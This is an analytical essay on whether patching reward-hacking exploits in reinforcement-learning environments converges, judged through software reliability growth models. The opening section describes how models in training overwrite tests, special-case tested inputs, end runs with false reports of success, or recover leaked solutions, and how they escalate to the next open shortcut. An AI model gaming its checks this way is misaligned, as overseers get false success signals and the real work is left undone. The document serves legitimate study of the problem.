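# Does patching exploits converge? What software reliability growth models suggest about reinforcement-learning environments

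## What is being compared, and what would it mean for patching to converge?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a second model grades the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. Developers train large language models this way on programming, mathematics and office work. An *environment* is a task packaged with everything a model needs to attempt it and a grader needs to score it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and report that the interviewees consistently ranked resistance to cheating as the most important quality of a good environment. One founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". In each iteration, somebody notices that the model can score well without doing the work, changes the environment, and tries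 again.

Software engineers have a much older cycle of testing a program, tracing a failure to its cause, fixing it and testing again. Since the 1970s, they have had statistical models of how failures become less frequent as fixes accumulate. Those models might also apply to patching exploits in reinforcement-learning environments. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says the same methods can be applied to AI agents that use tools, once someone has collected field records. Before fitting a curve, we need to define which parts of the two processes correspond and what it would mean for patching to converge.

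### One task and its verifier

In a small invented task, a workspace holds a program that computes fines on overdue library books, but the program goes wrong when a loan runs past the end of a year. The model in training (called the *policy* because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next action) is told to fix the bug, and it can read files, edit them and run commands. Three tests call the program with particular dates and compare the fine with the right amount. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise.

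The environment consists of the instruction, the workspace and the grading code. The *verifier* is the part that decides the reward, here the three tests and the script that runs them. A policy can satisfy the verifier by getting the date arithmetic right, but it can also overwrite the tests, special-case the three tested inputs and leave the program broken for every other loan, or end the run early with a report of success. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists these kinds of cheating among those known in coding environments and investigates another, in which the agent recovers the finished solution from project history that the builder forgot to remove. Overwriting tests is familiar enough that *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* deliberately introduced an environment with overwritable tests to compare remedies.

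A model can do this without intending to cheat. Training uses only the score, so it reinforces an exploit that scores well just as it would a real solution. NIST, the US standards agency, describes "reward hacking" as models converging on unintended solutions that bring a high reward.

An *exploit* is one attempt that earns the reward without doing the intended task. An *exploit mechanism* is the underlying flaw that many exploits share and that one adequate repair would close. Fifty attempts that overwrite the library tests therefore count as fifty exploits but one mechanism. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses "exploit" for a single successful instance, while *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the mechanism.

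A single mechanism can also work on many tasks. In KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics processors, every task uses the same grading code to time the result, so tampering with the timer would work on all of them, as Zhong and colleagues point out. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) likewise traces the weakness of whole benchmarks to shared design flaws rather than mistakes in individual tasks. A single task can also be open to several mechanisms. One task that Zhong and colleagues describe asks for a virtual display with three resolutions, and agents got past its verifier in three independent ways: fake software packages, a fake process, and a fake version of the program that the verifier queries. Checking that the program is genuine would not stop the other two.

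Whether two exploits share a mechanism is partly a matter of judgement. Suppose the developers of the library task respond to special-casing by adding a fourth test, and the policy then special-cases all four inputs. Under the definition above, this is the old mechanism, too few tested inputs, and the fourth test was not an adequate repair. Someone else might count it as a new discovery and so draw a different curve from the same events. The rule for what counts as a new mechanism therefore needs to be set before counting starts.

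A *patch* is a change to the environment meant to block a known exploit. Zeng and colleagues divide an environment into the instruction, the workspace in which the agent runs, the verifier, and a specification of which output files pass from the workspace to the grader. Their patches may alter anything except the instruction. Other responses to cheating do not count as patches. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, separate repair of the environment from two alternatives, docking the reward of suspicious attempts and dropping suspicious tasks or attempts from training, both of which leave the verifier as exploitable as before. (In much writing on coding agents "patch" has another meaning, the code that the agent submits. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, uses it so.)

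A patch can fail by leaving the flaw open or by rejecting honest work. Zeng and colleagues therefore accept a patch only after the change has been reviewed, solutions already known to be legitimate have been replayed, and a solver that has not seen the reference answer has made a new honest attempt. A verifier that rejects everything has no exploits, so patching counts as converging only if the legitimate solve rate, the share of honest attempts that the verifier accepts, stays up.

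### The software process beside it

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for software. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and a fault is the cause to which engineers trace it. A fault may lie dormant for years until some input activates it. An exploit mechanism can also lie dormant. The library tests were open to editing from the first day, but nothing came of it until an attempt edited them. The taxonomy's closest match for an exploit mechanism is the vulnerability, an internal fault that lets something external do harm. The taxonomy's use of "environment" does not carry over, because there it means whatever surrounds a system, including its users.

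| Debugging a program | Patching an environment | In the library task |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Exploit mechanism | The policy can edit the test files |
| Failure | Exploit | One attempt overwrites the tests and earns the reward |
| Tester | Policy | The model in training |
| Fix | Patch | The verifier runs its own protected copy of the tests |

The match is weakest in the third row. A tester chooses inputs from a plan or imitates ordinary users, whereas a policy's attempts shift toward whatever has earned reward before.

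### Four things that "patching converges" can mean

Somebody who says that patching converges may be making any of these claims:

1. No exploit mechanism remains.
2. Attackers find new mechanisms ever more rarely.
3. A given attacker's success rate falls to zero.
4. It stays at zero for stronger attackers.

Claim (1) is only about the environment, while the other three also depend on who is searching and how. If (1) is true and nobody changes the environment afterwards, the other three follow. But (1) can't be inferred from any record of attacks, since discoveries may become rare either because few mechanisms are left or because the attackers keep looking in the same places. Claim (2) also doesn't imply (3), because an attacker can keep succeeding through an old route that a patch failed to close, without discovering anything new.

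Claim (3) must specify a rate of zero because even a low rate may let training reinforce exploits. In the set-up of Lu and colleagues, the policy makes 256 attempts between model updates. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of being an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit per update would be about 92%, and one rewarded exploit is enough for training to begin reinforcing it.

A made-up example based on the library task shows how (3) can hold while (1) is false. In it, the environment has three mechanisms: the tests can be edited, they cover too few inputs, and the corrected program is still in the project history. An attacker, A, makes a hundred attempts per round and never looks at the project history.

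In the first round, 70 attempts succeed, all by overwriting the tests, and the developers move the tests out of reach. In the second round, 40 succeed by special-casing the tested dates, and the developers have the verifier draw fresh dates for every run. From the third round on, A's true success rate is zero and will stay zero however many rounds follow, so claim (3) is true of A. The number of new mechanisms found in each round is one, one, zero, zero, zero, so claim (2) appears to hold as well. But the answer is still in the history, where A doesn't look. A second attacker, B, looks there and succeeds on its first day, so claim (4) fails. A's record would be the same if the developers had also removed the answer from the history.

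Rajan writes that a hackability rate "describes the tests and the attacker together". Zhong and colleagues similarly limit their claim to the attacker they tested. Under their stopping rule, they declare a task "robust against the current hacker" after the attacking model fails three times in a row, which is claim (3) based on three attempts. Zeng and colleagues address claim (4) by asking whether a weaker model, given more computing time, can prepare a verifier for stronger ones.

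An attacker can be stronger because it is a more capable model, makes more attempts, or has better information, such as a description of known exploits (a *hinted* attack) or the verifier's code (a *verifier-aware* attack). Claim (4) is hard to do without in training, because the attacker is the policy itself and the purpose of training is to improve it. Lu and colleagues therefore patch during training. They argue that hardening an environment beforehand tests it only against the initial policy.

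### The worry and the hope

An optimiser barred from one shortcut may take the next best one still open. Arbital's article on AI alignment, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, explains why. Banning a high-scoring behaviour doesn't change how the others score, so the new optimum is likely to be a similar one that the wording of the ban just fails to cover. In the article's example, programmers ask an AI for human happiness and catch it planning to administer heroin. When they forbid heroin, it turns to cocaine, and when they forbid a list of drugs, it looks into inventing one that is not on the list. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that is forbidden to break white vases and so breaks a blue one. In the terms used above, each of these rules blocks an exploit but leaves the mechanism in place.

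According to Arbital, the argument applies only if something is searching for whatever meets the criterion, the space of options is too rich to list, and the designers can't state exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose as the centre. Chess has far too many options to list, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches. How much weight the worry should get for an environment depends on where its verifier falls between these cases, and verifiers surely differ.

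A commenter addressed as Paul replied under the article that the difficulty applies mainly to one kind of design, an explicit target with ad hoc exclusions added. He thought this design was "totally doomed" and therefore unlikely to be built. Training against a test suite that developers patch as they find flaws looks similar, although a patch can also change the verifier's basic design rather than just add an exclusion. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that current agents often escalate when a developer closes one avenue for cheating. If so, the next shortcut may be worse than the last.

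The hope is that flaws are finite and each patch removes one, an idea that comes from software. Sommerville (2008), in *Reliability growth models*, describes the simplest such model, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972. It assumes that every repair is correct and lowers the failure rate by the same amount. He adds that real repairs sometimes fail or introduce new faults, and that the most common faults tend to surface first, so later repairs lower the failure rate by less. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) disputes that the pool of flaws is finite, arguing that frequent releases keep adding new ones.

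The worry and the hope do not conflict over a single round, because a policy can move to the next shortcut after every patch and still run out of shortcuts if the list is finite. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a theorem that gives the other conditions for this hope. The
 theorem is about attacks on AI systems in general, but "attack" can be read as "mechanism" here. There are N mechanisms, and each one still open has at least a probability ε of being discovered in every round, whatever has happened before. If every reported mechanism is effectively repaired and no later change undoes a repair, the probability that any mechanism is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. This bound goes to zero as t grows, so claim (1) eventually comes true.

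The guarantee depends mostly on the discovery condition. With 20 mechanisms and ε at 5%, the bound guarantees a clean environment with 95% confidence after 120 rounds. With ε at 0.1%, it takes about 6,000. In the library task's history, attacker A had no chance of finding the leftover solution, so ε was zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The same paper shows that if the list is infinite and improving policies keep bringing new entries within reach, each mechanism can still be repaired in finite time while every round has some other mechanism open. Claim (1) is then never true, even though every patch works and every known flaw gets fixed.

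## How do reliability growth models describe the decline in failures?

The first users of these models needed to decide when to stop testing a program and release it, and did not expect to prove it free of faults. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, explain why testing cannot provide such a proof. Any useful program accepts far more combinations of inputs than anyone could try, and a combination that fails may differ by a single bit from one that works. They instead propose estimating the *failure intensity*, the expected number of failures per hour of running, with a stated level of confidence.

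To get that estimate, a team first agrees with its customers on what counts as a failure, what failure intensity they will tolerate, and how often users will run each kind of operation (the *operational profile*). Testers then choose test cases in those proportions, record how long the program runs between failures, and continue until a fitted model estimates that the failure intensity is below the target. A stricter target raises the cost of testing but lowers the cost of repairs and compensation after release, and the best target minimises the sum of these costs.

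The mathematics came partly from hardware. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, mentions a 1956 model from Northrop Aircraft for complex systems whose engineers keep correcting the design. In 1972, Jelinski and Moranda and, independently, Shooman proposed nearly identical models for software. These early models measured calendar time, so two weeks in which nobody used the program could look like an improvement. In 1975 Musa proposed measuring execution time instead, which is the time a processor spends running the program. For a reinforcement-learning environment, the natural measure would be the number of attempts. Goel and Okumoto turned the Jelinski-Moranda model into a smooth curve in 1979, and Musa and Okumoto proposed a curve with no upper limit on total failures in 1984.

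### Jelinski-Moranda: equal faults, one fewer after each fix

The program starts with N faults. Each shows itself at random, at the same rate of φ per hour, so the chance that a given fault stays hidden for t hours is e^(−φt). The rates of independent faults add up, which gives the whole program a failure rate of Nφ at the start. Every failure leads to a fix, and every fix removes one fault. By the time testers are waiting for the i-th failure, i − 1 faults have gone, and the rate is

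φ(N − i + 1).

The average wait for that failure is 1 divided by this rate.

Take a program with five faults and a φ of 0.01 per hour:

| Failure | Faults present | Failure rate per hour | Average wait (hours) | Average total time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| 2nd | 4 | 0.04 | 25 | 45 |
| 3rd | 3 | 0.03 | 33 | 78 |
| 4th | 2 | 0.02 | 50 | 128 |
| 5th | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 228 |

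At the start, the program has a 61% chance (e^(−0.5)) of running for ten hours without failing. The chance rises to 90% after the fourth fix and 100% after the fifth, when no faults are left. The last fault is no harder to find than the others were, but it accounts for 100 of the 228 hours because no other faults remain to add to the failure rate.

In practice, testers don't know N or φ and have to estimate both from the waits. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the values of N and φ that make the observed waits most probable. For any candidate N, the best φ is the number of failures divided by the total "fault-hours" of exposure, which is the sum, over all the waits, of each wait's length times the number of faults present during it.

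Suppose testers of the five-fault program have seen three failures, after waits of 20, 25 and 33⅓ hours. The maximum likelihood estimate of N is then 5, which is correct. If the third wait were 60 hours instead, the estimate would be 3, implying that no faults remain. If it were 20 hours or less, the estimate would be infinite. Given the first two waits, the third has a 45% chance of being 20 hours or less, and about a 24% chance of being at least 48 hours, which is long enough to reduce the estimate to 3.

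Three failures are too few for a serious fit, but the infinite estimates of N follow a general rule, which Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, takes from Littlewood and Verrall. The estimate is finite only if a straight line through the successive waits between failures slopes upward. Without that upward trend, the model fits best when it treats the fixes as having had no effect.

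### Two curves, with and without a ceiling

In the Jelinski-Moranda model, each fault has shown itself by time t with probability 1 − e^(−φt), so the expected number of failures by then is N(1 − e^(−φt)). Goel and Okumoto kept this curve but let the actual number of faults vary around an average. With a for the expected total and b for the rate of each fault, the expected number of failures by time t is

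m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The curve levels off at a. Its slope is the failure intensity, abe^(−bt), which equals b(a − m(t)), so the intensity is still proportional to the expected number of faults remaining. Failures follow a *Poisson process*, which means that the counts in separate stretches of time are independent and the average count in any stretch is the rise in m(t) over it. Lyu regards the two models as indistinguishable for practical purposes. He also suggests that the curve often fits programs with unequal faults because it is a first approximation to the true curve for any finite collection of faults, whatever their rates. The approximation gets worse as the rates spread out.

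Musa's 1975 model has the same shape. Musa and Ackerman apply it to a project that had produced 98 failures and estimate a total of 105, with an upper 95% limit of 115. If seven of 105 faults remain, the failure intensity should have fallen to one fifteenth of its starting value of 12.97 failures per hour, or about 0.86. The fitting program estimated 0.85, with an upper 95% limit of 1.47. To help the manager decide when to release, it also forecast with 95% confidence that the team would reach its target after at most 14 more failures and about ten more hours of testing.

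Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, changed the assumption about what a fix achieves. In the earlier models each fix lowers the failure intensity by the same amount. In theirs, each lowers it by the same proportion, so after m expected failures the intensity has fallen from its initial value λ0 to λ0e^(−θm). The constant θ sets how much each fix is worth. Since the intensity is also the rate at which m grows, dm/dt = λ0e^(−θm). Moving the exponential to the left gives e^(θm) dm = λ0 dt, and integrating from time zero gives

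m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ0θt).

The failure intensity is then λ0/(1 + λ0θt), which falls towards zero as testing continues. But the expected number of failures grows logarithmically, so it keeps increasing without limit.

The two curves can start out almost identical. In the comparison below, Goel-Okumoto has the parameters of the five-fault program (a = 5, b = 0.01). Musa-Okumoto has the same initial intensity, 0.05 per hour, and θ = 0.223, so each expected failure cuts the intensity by a fifth.

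| Hours of testing | Expected failures, Goel-Okumoto | Expected failures, Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 3.16 | 3.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 11.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | 21.2 |

The first 50 hours of failures are not enough to tell the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves apart, but the two models differ on whether patching converges. Under Goel-Okumoto, the program eventually runs out of faults, which would mean that no exploit mechanism remains. Under Musa-Okumoto, discoveries become ever rarer, but the faults never run out. The modeller assumes one outcome or the other before seeing any data, so a good fit to either curve is weak evidence that its long-run behaviour is right.

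Musa and Ackerman recommend the logarithmic model for programs whose users run a few operations very often and the rest rarely, because some faults in these programs are much more likely than others to cause failures. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) describes research at Bell Labs that applied the model to early field use of AT&T's telephone switching systems, which had several million lines of code.

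### Faults of different sizes, fixes of uncertain value

In this literature, the "size" of a fault is its contribution to the failure rate, not the number of lines that are wrong. Lyu explains that size depends on how many inputs trigger the fault and how often users supply those inputs. It is unlikely that all the faults in a program are the same in both respects.

An experiment reported in *Software reliability* ran a program repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate the failure rate of each error separately. The times between failures were very nearly exponentially distributed, as Jelinski and Moranda had assumed. But the rates of individual errors varied widely, which, according to the abstract, invalidates many of the popular models. The logarithm of the program's failure rate fell almost linearly as errors were corrected, so each fix reduced the rate by a roughly constant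 proportion. Musa and Okumoto had assumed this pattern, though it was observed only over the range of errors the experiment reached.

Littlewood's model of 1981 keeps a finite number of faults and gives each its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive quantities) with average α/β. Now the passage of time carries information. A fault that has stayed hidden for t hours is probably a small one, and Bayes' rule lowers its expected rate to α/(β + t). With N − i + 1 faults left, the expected failure rate of the program is

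(N − i + 1)α/(β + t).

The failure rate therefore falls both because fixes remove faults and because the faults that survive testing tend to be small. It also falls during hours without a failure, whereas the Jelinski-Moranda rate changes only when a fault is fixed.

With α = 1 and β = 100 hours, the five-fault program again begins at 0.05 failures per hour. If testers fix three faults in the first 100 hours, the expected rate falls to 0.01, half the Jelinski-Moranda figure. The rate is lower because the remaining faults tend to be small, which also makes them slow to appear. A particular fault has a 9% chance of still being hidden after 1,000 hours, compared with about 0.005% in the Jelinski-Moranda version.

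The older model by Littlewood and Verrall, from 1973, describes only the waits between failures and does not count faults. The i-th wait is exponential, and its rate is drawn at random from a gamma distribution with average α/ψ(i), where ψ(i) is a function that normally increases with every repair. Repairs therefore help on average, but the next draw may be higher than the last, so the model allows for a repair that makes the program worse. If α = 2 and ψ(i) = 20 + 20i, for example, the first repair lowers the average failure rate by a third, from 0.05 to 0.033, but has a 35% chance of making the program fail more often.

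### What the models take for granted

Most of these models share four assumptions, and each one does a particular job in the mathematics.

- Testing resembles use. The constants φ, b and λ0 describe the program and its inputs jointly. If users supply different inputs from those the testers chose, every fault has a new rate and the fitted curve no longer applies. A known difference can be corrected for. In the project with 98 failures, testers had deliberately cut out repetitive cases, and Musa and Ackerman counted each hour of testing as two hours of ordinary use.

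- Failures are independent. This lets the modeller add the rates of separate faults, and multiply the probabilities of successive waits to get the likelihood of the whole record. The evidence is mixed. Lyu cites a study by Musa of 15 projects that found no significant correlation between failures. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, saw some signs of correlation in data that Musa had collected, and suspected that runs of short waits came from poor fixes.

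- Each fix is immediate and correct. The number i can then count failures and removed faults at once. A delay does little harm, since the analyst can ignore repeat failures from a fault that is waiting for repair. An incorrect fix does more, because the model subtracts a fault that is still there. Littlewood and Verrall relax this assumption, and later models treat faulty repair in more detail.

- The program otherwise stays the same. Only then are N and a constants that a longer record can pin down. When developers add code halfway through testing, the failures before and after come from different programs, and one curve has to serve for both.

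The last of these may have broken down in Musa's "System 40" record. Littlewood and Sofer found significant improvement over the whole record but none within either half, as if reliability had jumped in the middle. Musa could recall no change in testing that would explain it. Littlewood and Sofer remark that no growth model could be expected to do well on such data.

The models of Jelinski and Moranda, Goel and Okumoto, and Musa (1975) also assume that all faults are equal in size, so the failure rate depends on how many faults remain and not on which ones. This assumption causes much of the trouble with their predictions.

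### How well the models have predicted

Analysts can test a model by checking its past forecasts. After each failure, they fit the model to all the failure data so far, use it to forecast a probability distribution for the time until the next failure, and compare that forecast with the actual time. If the forecasts are sound, about half of the actual times should fall below the forecast median, and about a tenth should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution. If the model is over-optimistic, failures arrive earlier than forecast more often than this.

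Littlewood and Sofer did this about ten years after the first models appeared, using Musa's published records for seventeen programs, which they considered the only readily available data of reasonable quality. Simple trend tests showed reliability growth in only a few of the seventeen. Apart from System 40, they concentrated on those few, which should have favoured the model. In almost every record they analysed, Jelinski-Moranda predicted better reliability than the program went on to show. For System 3, the best estimate from the 25th failure onwards was that no faults were left, yet the program kept failing until the record ended at the 38th failure. Something similar happened with System 40 between its 76th and 99th failures. For another program, the estimate of N stayed infinite throughout the first 150 failures. So flukes like those in the three-failure example can persist in long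 records.

Part of the error came from maximum likelihood estimation. Littlewood and Sofer replaced its single best values with a range of plausible ones, weighted by how well they explained the data, and the forecasts improved on every record they analysed. Most forecasts were still too optimistic, which they attributed to the assumption that every fault contributes equally to the failure rate. If faults are unequal, the true failure rate drops steeply with the early fixes and then flattens out. Jelinski-Moranda fits a straight line to this curve, and the line ends below it, so the model underestimates the current failure rate. If this explanation is right, the fitted line should start lower and become flatter as failures accumulate, and it did in all of Musa's records that they analysed.

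Models that treat faults as unequal were an obvious remedy, and Littlewood and Sofer thought preliminary results with one of them looked notably better. But when Abdel-Ghaly compared a wide range of models on real failure records, including the Littlewood and Littlewood-Verrall models, their accuracy varied from one record to the next. He concluded that no model could be trusted to be universally useful.

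A later comparison with more data reached much the same result. In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013) gathered failure records for 38 projects from published papers, 32 of them industrial and six open-source. They fitted eight models to the first two thirds of each record and tested them on the final third. They counted a forecast of total failures as good if it was within 10% of the actual number, and scored the average error along the curve separately. Musa-Okumoto could fit every record. On industrial projects, it and an S-shaped model, in which discoveries start slowly while testers learn the product, performed best on fit and prediction combined, but they did well on only slightly more than half of the records. The S-shaped model puts a ceiling on total failures and Musa-Okumoto does not, so their success does not favour either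 view of how many faults there are.

The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a chapter of a report on American defence systems, criticises these models most strongly, concluding that they have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development. The main reason it gives is that reliability often doesn't rise steadily, because fixes introduce new defects. It adds that the same software can be more or less reliable depending on how it is used, and that the models omit interactions with hardware and much else about the software's operating environment. The council prefers predictions based on measurable properties of the code and its history, such as how much of the code developers have recently changed.

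This verdict is about software that is still being written, where the assumption that the program otherwise stays the same is weakest. Musa and Ackerman describe a method for system testing, when the program is complete and testers can imitate its users. The models deserve more trust there, but they have also produced overly optimistic forecasts from carefully collected data, so a complete program doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

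Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, concluded that users should run several models on their own failure data and rely on whichever has been forecasting those data well, rather than look for the best model in general. Lyu reports two refinements that have improved predictions. One corrects a model for the bias in its own earlier forecasts, and the other averages several models, preferably ones whose biases tend to cancel. These methods all need a fairly long run of failures on which to score the models. Many teams don't have one because, as the National Research Council points out, developers work until the software passes all the automated tests they have written, which often leaves no failures to fit.

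## Can a falling discovery curve show that the supply is finite?

Every Goel-Okumoto curve levels off, so the total it estimates from a record of failures partly reflects the model's assumption that the supply is finite. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which reviews growth models for forecasting outages of machine-learning services, lists a finite number of defects among their typical assumptions. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) classifies nine models by whether they assume a finite total and places Musa-Okumoto among those that do not.

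### Two curves that agree for twenty weeks

Suppose that testers put the same effort into a program every week, so that weeks can stand for effort. One analyst describes the failures with a Goel-Okumoto curve that has a = 100 and b = 0.05 per week. Another uses a Musa-Okumoto curve with λ0 = 5 per week and θ = 0.01355. Both curves start at five failures a week, since ab = 5 and λ0 = 5. By week 20 the expected numbers of failures are

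Goel-Okumoto: 100(1 − e^(−0.05 × 20)) = 100(1 − 0.368) = 63.2

Musa-Okumoto: (1/0.01355) ln(1 + 5 × 0.01355 × 20) = 73.8 × ln 2.355 = 63.2.

The same calculation for other weeks gives:

| Week | Expected failures, Goel-Okumoto | Expected failures, Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 38 |
| 20 | 63 | 63 |
| 60 | 95 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 312 |

During the first 20 weeks, the two curves never differ by more than about 1.2 failures, which is far less than the random variation in the counts. Under either model, the count by week 20 is a Poisson variable with a mean of 63 and a standard deviation of about 8, so 55 or 71 failures would be unremarkable. The exact failure times help very little. Even an analyst who knew all four parameters in advance and applied the best possible test to those times would pick the right curve only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

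Waiting helps with this particular choice. Between weeks 20 and 60, one curve predicts 32 more failures and the other 57, and a real count will usually be clearly closer to one of them. But nobody knows the parameters in advance, and an analyst who believes in a ceiling can raise it. Suppose the failures follow the Musa-Okumoto curve exactly, and the analyst keeps fitting a Goel-Okumoto curve through two points, the present count and the count at half the present time:

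| Week of the fit | Failures so far | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63 | 111 |
| 60 | 120 | 152 |
| 200 | 198 | 218 |
| 1,000 | 312 | 324 |

The program seems closer to finished at each date, as the estimated number of remaining failures falls from 48 to 12, even though the process that generates them never ends. The warning sign is that the estimated total, in the last column, rises with every fit. A single fit would not show this, so an analyst should repeat the fit as the record grows and report all the results.

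### Infinite and unstable totals

The Jelinski-Moranda model gives no finite total whenever the waits between failures have no upward trend, as the three-failure example showed. Littlewood and Verrall proved this rule in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability* (1981). They attributed many of the model's "nonsensical results" to records in which reliability was getting worse, and advised users to check for an upward trend in the waits before fitting anything.

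A program can fail this check even if every repair works. Early in the testing of a large program, fixes have removed only a small share of the faults, so the failure rate has hardly changed, and whether the waits between failures appear to lengthen depends on chance. Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, calculated that about half of the estimates of the number of faults at this stage will be infinite.

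Finite estimates can be just as hard to use. Spreij fitted the model repeatedly to failures from an automation project at the Dutch Aerospace Laboratory. The estimated total was 123 after 10 failures, 16 after 14, 111 after 20 and 39 after 30. The estimate after 14 failures implied that two faults remained, and the upper 70% confidence limit on the total was 18, but the program then failed at least 26 more times. Estimates from the 30th failure to the 40th were steadier, between 38 and 47, but two of them were still below the 40 failures eventually observed.

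The weekly example has more data, but its estimate of the total is still imprecise. Suppose the Goel-Okumoto model is right, the expected total, a, is 100, and 63 failures have occurred by week 20. In 95% of such records, the fitted total will fall between roughly 75 and 450. The range is wide because the curve bends only slightly in the first 20 weeks, and a slightly straighter record gives a much higher total.

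More testing narrows this range, but only up to a point. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the estimates are not consistent, which means they need not approach the true values no matter how long the observation lasts. In this model, the total number of failures a program will produce is random, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 in the example. After the last failure, further weeks of testing add no information about the mean.

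Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen, in *Large Sample Theory for Statistical Inference in Several Software Reliability Models*, therefore kept the observation period fixed and let the number of faults grow. They show that the probability that estimates exist then approaches one in the Musa, Goel-Okumoto and Littlewood models. Their theory is meant for programs with many faults, of which testers have found a sizable share but not nearly all. An environment with five or ten exploit mechanisms has far fewer faults than such programs.

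### What one history cannot distinguish

Better estimation would not remove the problem, because quite different assumptions can produce the same record of failures. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, showed this by treating the well-known models as one family, in which each fault has its own failure rate and disappears the first time it causes a failure. The models differ only in the pattern of these rates.

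We cannot tell the Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models apart from a single failure history. Jelinski-Moranda has a fixed number of faults, while in Goel-Okumoto the number is a random draw. Given the number of failures by a certain time, both models assign the same probabilities to when those failures occurred. That leaves only the number of failures to distinguish them, and we cannot tell from one number whether it came from a fixed population or from a random one with an unknown mean. Their likelihood functions do differ, so the two models can give different predictions from data that fit both equally well.

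Both of these models assume a finite supply. Miller observed that a program can contain infinitely many faults and still have a finite failure rate. Suppose the most active fault causes 2.5 failures a week, the next 1.25, the next 0.625, with the rate halving each time. The rates add up to five failures a week. Testers remove the more active faults early, so failures become rarer, but the faults never run out. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* explains infinite models by saying that repairs introduce new faults, but the supply in this example is infinite even though every repair is perfect.

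Miller then described a group of models with an adjustable shape parameter. When the parameter is positive, the supply of faults is finite and the model is Littlewood's, in which faults have unequal rates. At zero the model is Musa-Okumoto, and at zero or below the supply is infinite. The predicted curves change smoothly as the parameter passes through zero, so there is "no sharp demarcation" between finite and infinite models on a record of limited length. Miller added that if the true parameter is close enough to zero, an infinite model may well fit failures from a program with finitely many faults better than the true model does.

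In Littlewood's model with 835 faults, α = 0.1 and β = 16.7 weeks, a fault remains hidden for t weeks with probability (β/(β + t))^α, so the expected number of failures by week t is 835(1 − (16.7/(16.7 + t))^0.1). That gives 38 by week 10, 63 by week 20 and 118 by week 60, when Musa-Okumoto gives 120. Even by week 1,000, Littlewood's model gives 281 and Musa-Okumoto only 312. A count near 120 at week 60 would therefore be strong evidence against a ceiling of 100, but it wouldn't show whether the program has 835 faults or infinitely many.

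Even a completely flat curve does not show whether the supply of faults is finite, because the remaining faults may cause failures so rarely that nobody would expect to see one in the time available. Miller concluded that predictions may need evidence beyond the program's own past failures, such as patterns of failure rates that experiments have found in similar software.

Repeating the test helps somewhat. Miller describes an experiment by Nagel in which each program was debugged 50 separate times, starting from the uncorrected version each time. This lets an experimenter estimate the failure rate of each known fault, with more runs giving a more precise estimate. An environment developer could do the same by keeping an unpatched copy and repeatedly running fresh attackers against it, but the results would still omit any mechanism that no run finds.

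### When the testers slow down

So far, we have assumed that effort is the same every week. In practice, it often falls towards the end of a project as people move to other work, and this can produce the same falling discovery curve as a shrinking supply.

Suppose developers find one new exploit mechanism per 2,000 attempts to exploit an environment, however many they have already found, so the supply never runs out. They start at 10,000 attempts a week, and this rate declines continuously in proportion to e^(−0.05t), where t is in weeks. They find five mechanisms a week at first, and reach a total of 39 by week 10 and 63 by week 20. These totals exactly follow the Goel-Okumoto curve from the earlier example, so an analyst who fits that curve to the weekly log will estimate that 100 mechanisms exist. But 100 is only the number the developers would eventually find if their attempts kept declining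 at this rate, because they would make 200,000 attempts in all. If we plot the same finds against attempts instead of weeks, they form a straight line with no sign of a ceiling.

Rising effort causes the opposite mistake. If the supply is 100 mechanisms that are equally easy to find, and developers find five a week, then 40 are left after 12 weeks, and finding five a week takes 2.5 times as many attempts as it did at the start. If developers make those extra attempts, the weekly count stays flat even though they have found more than half of the supply.

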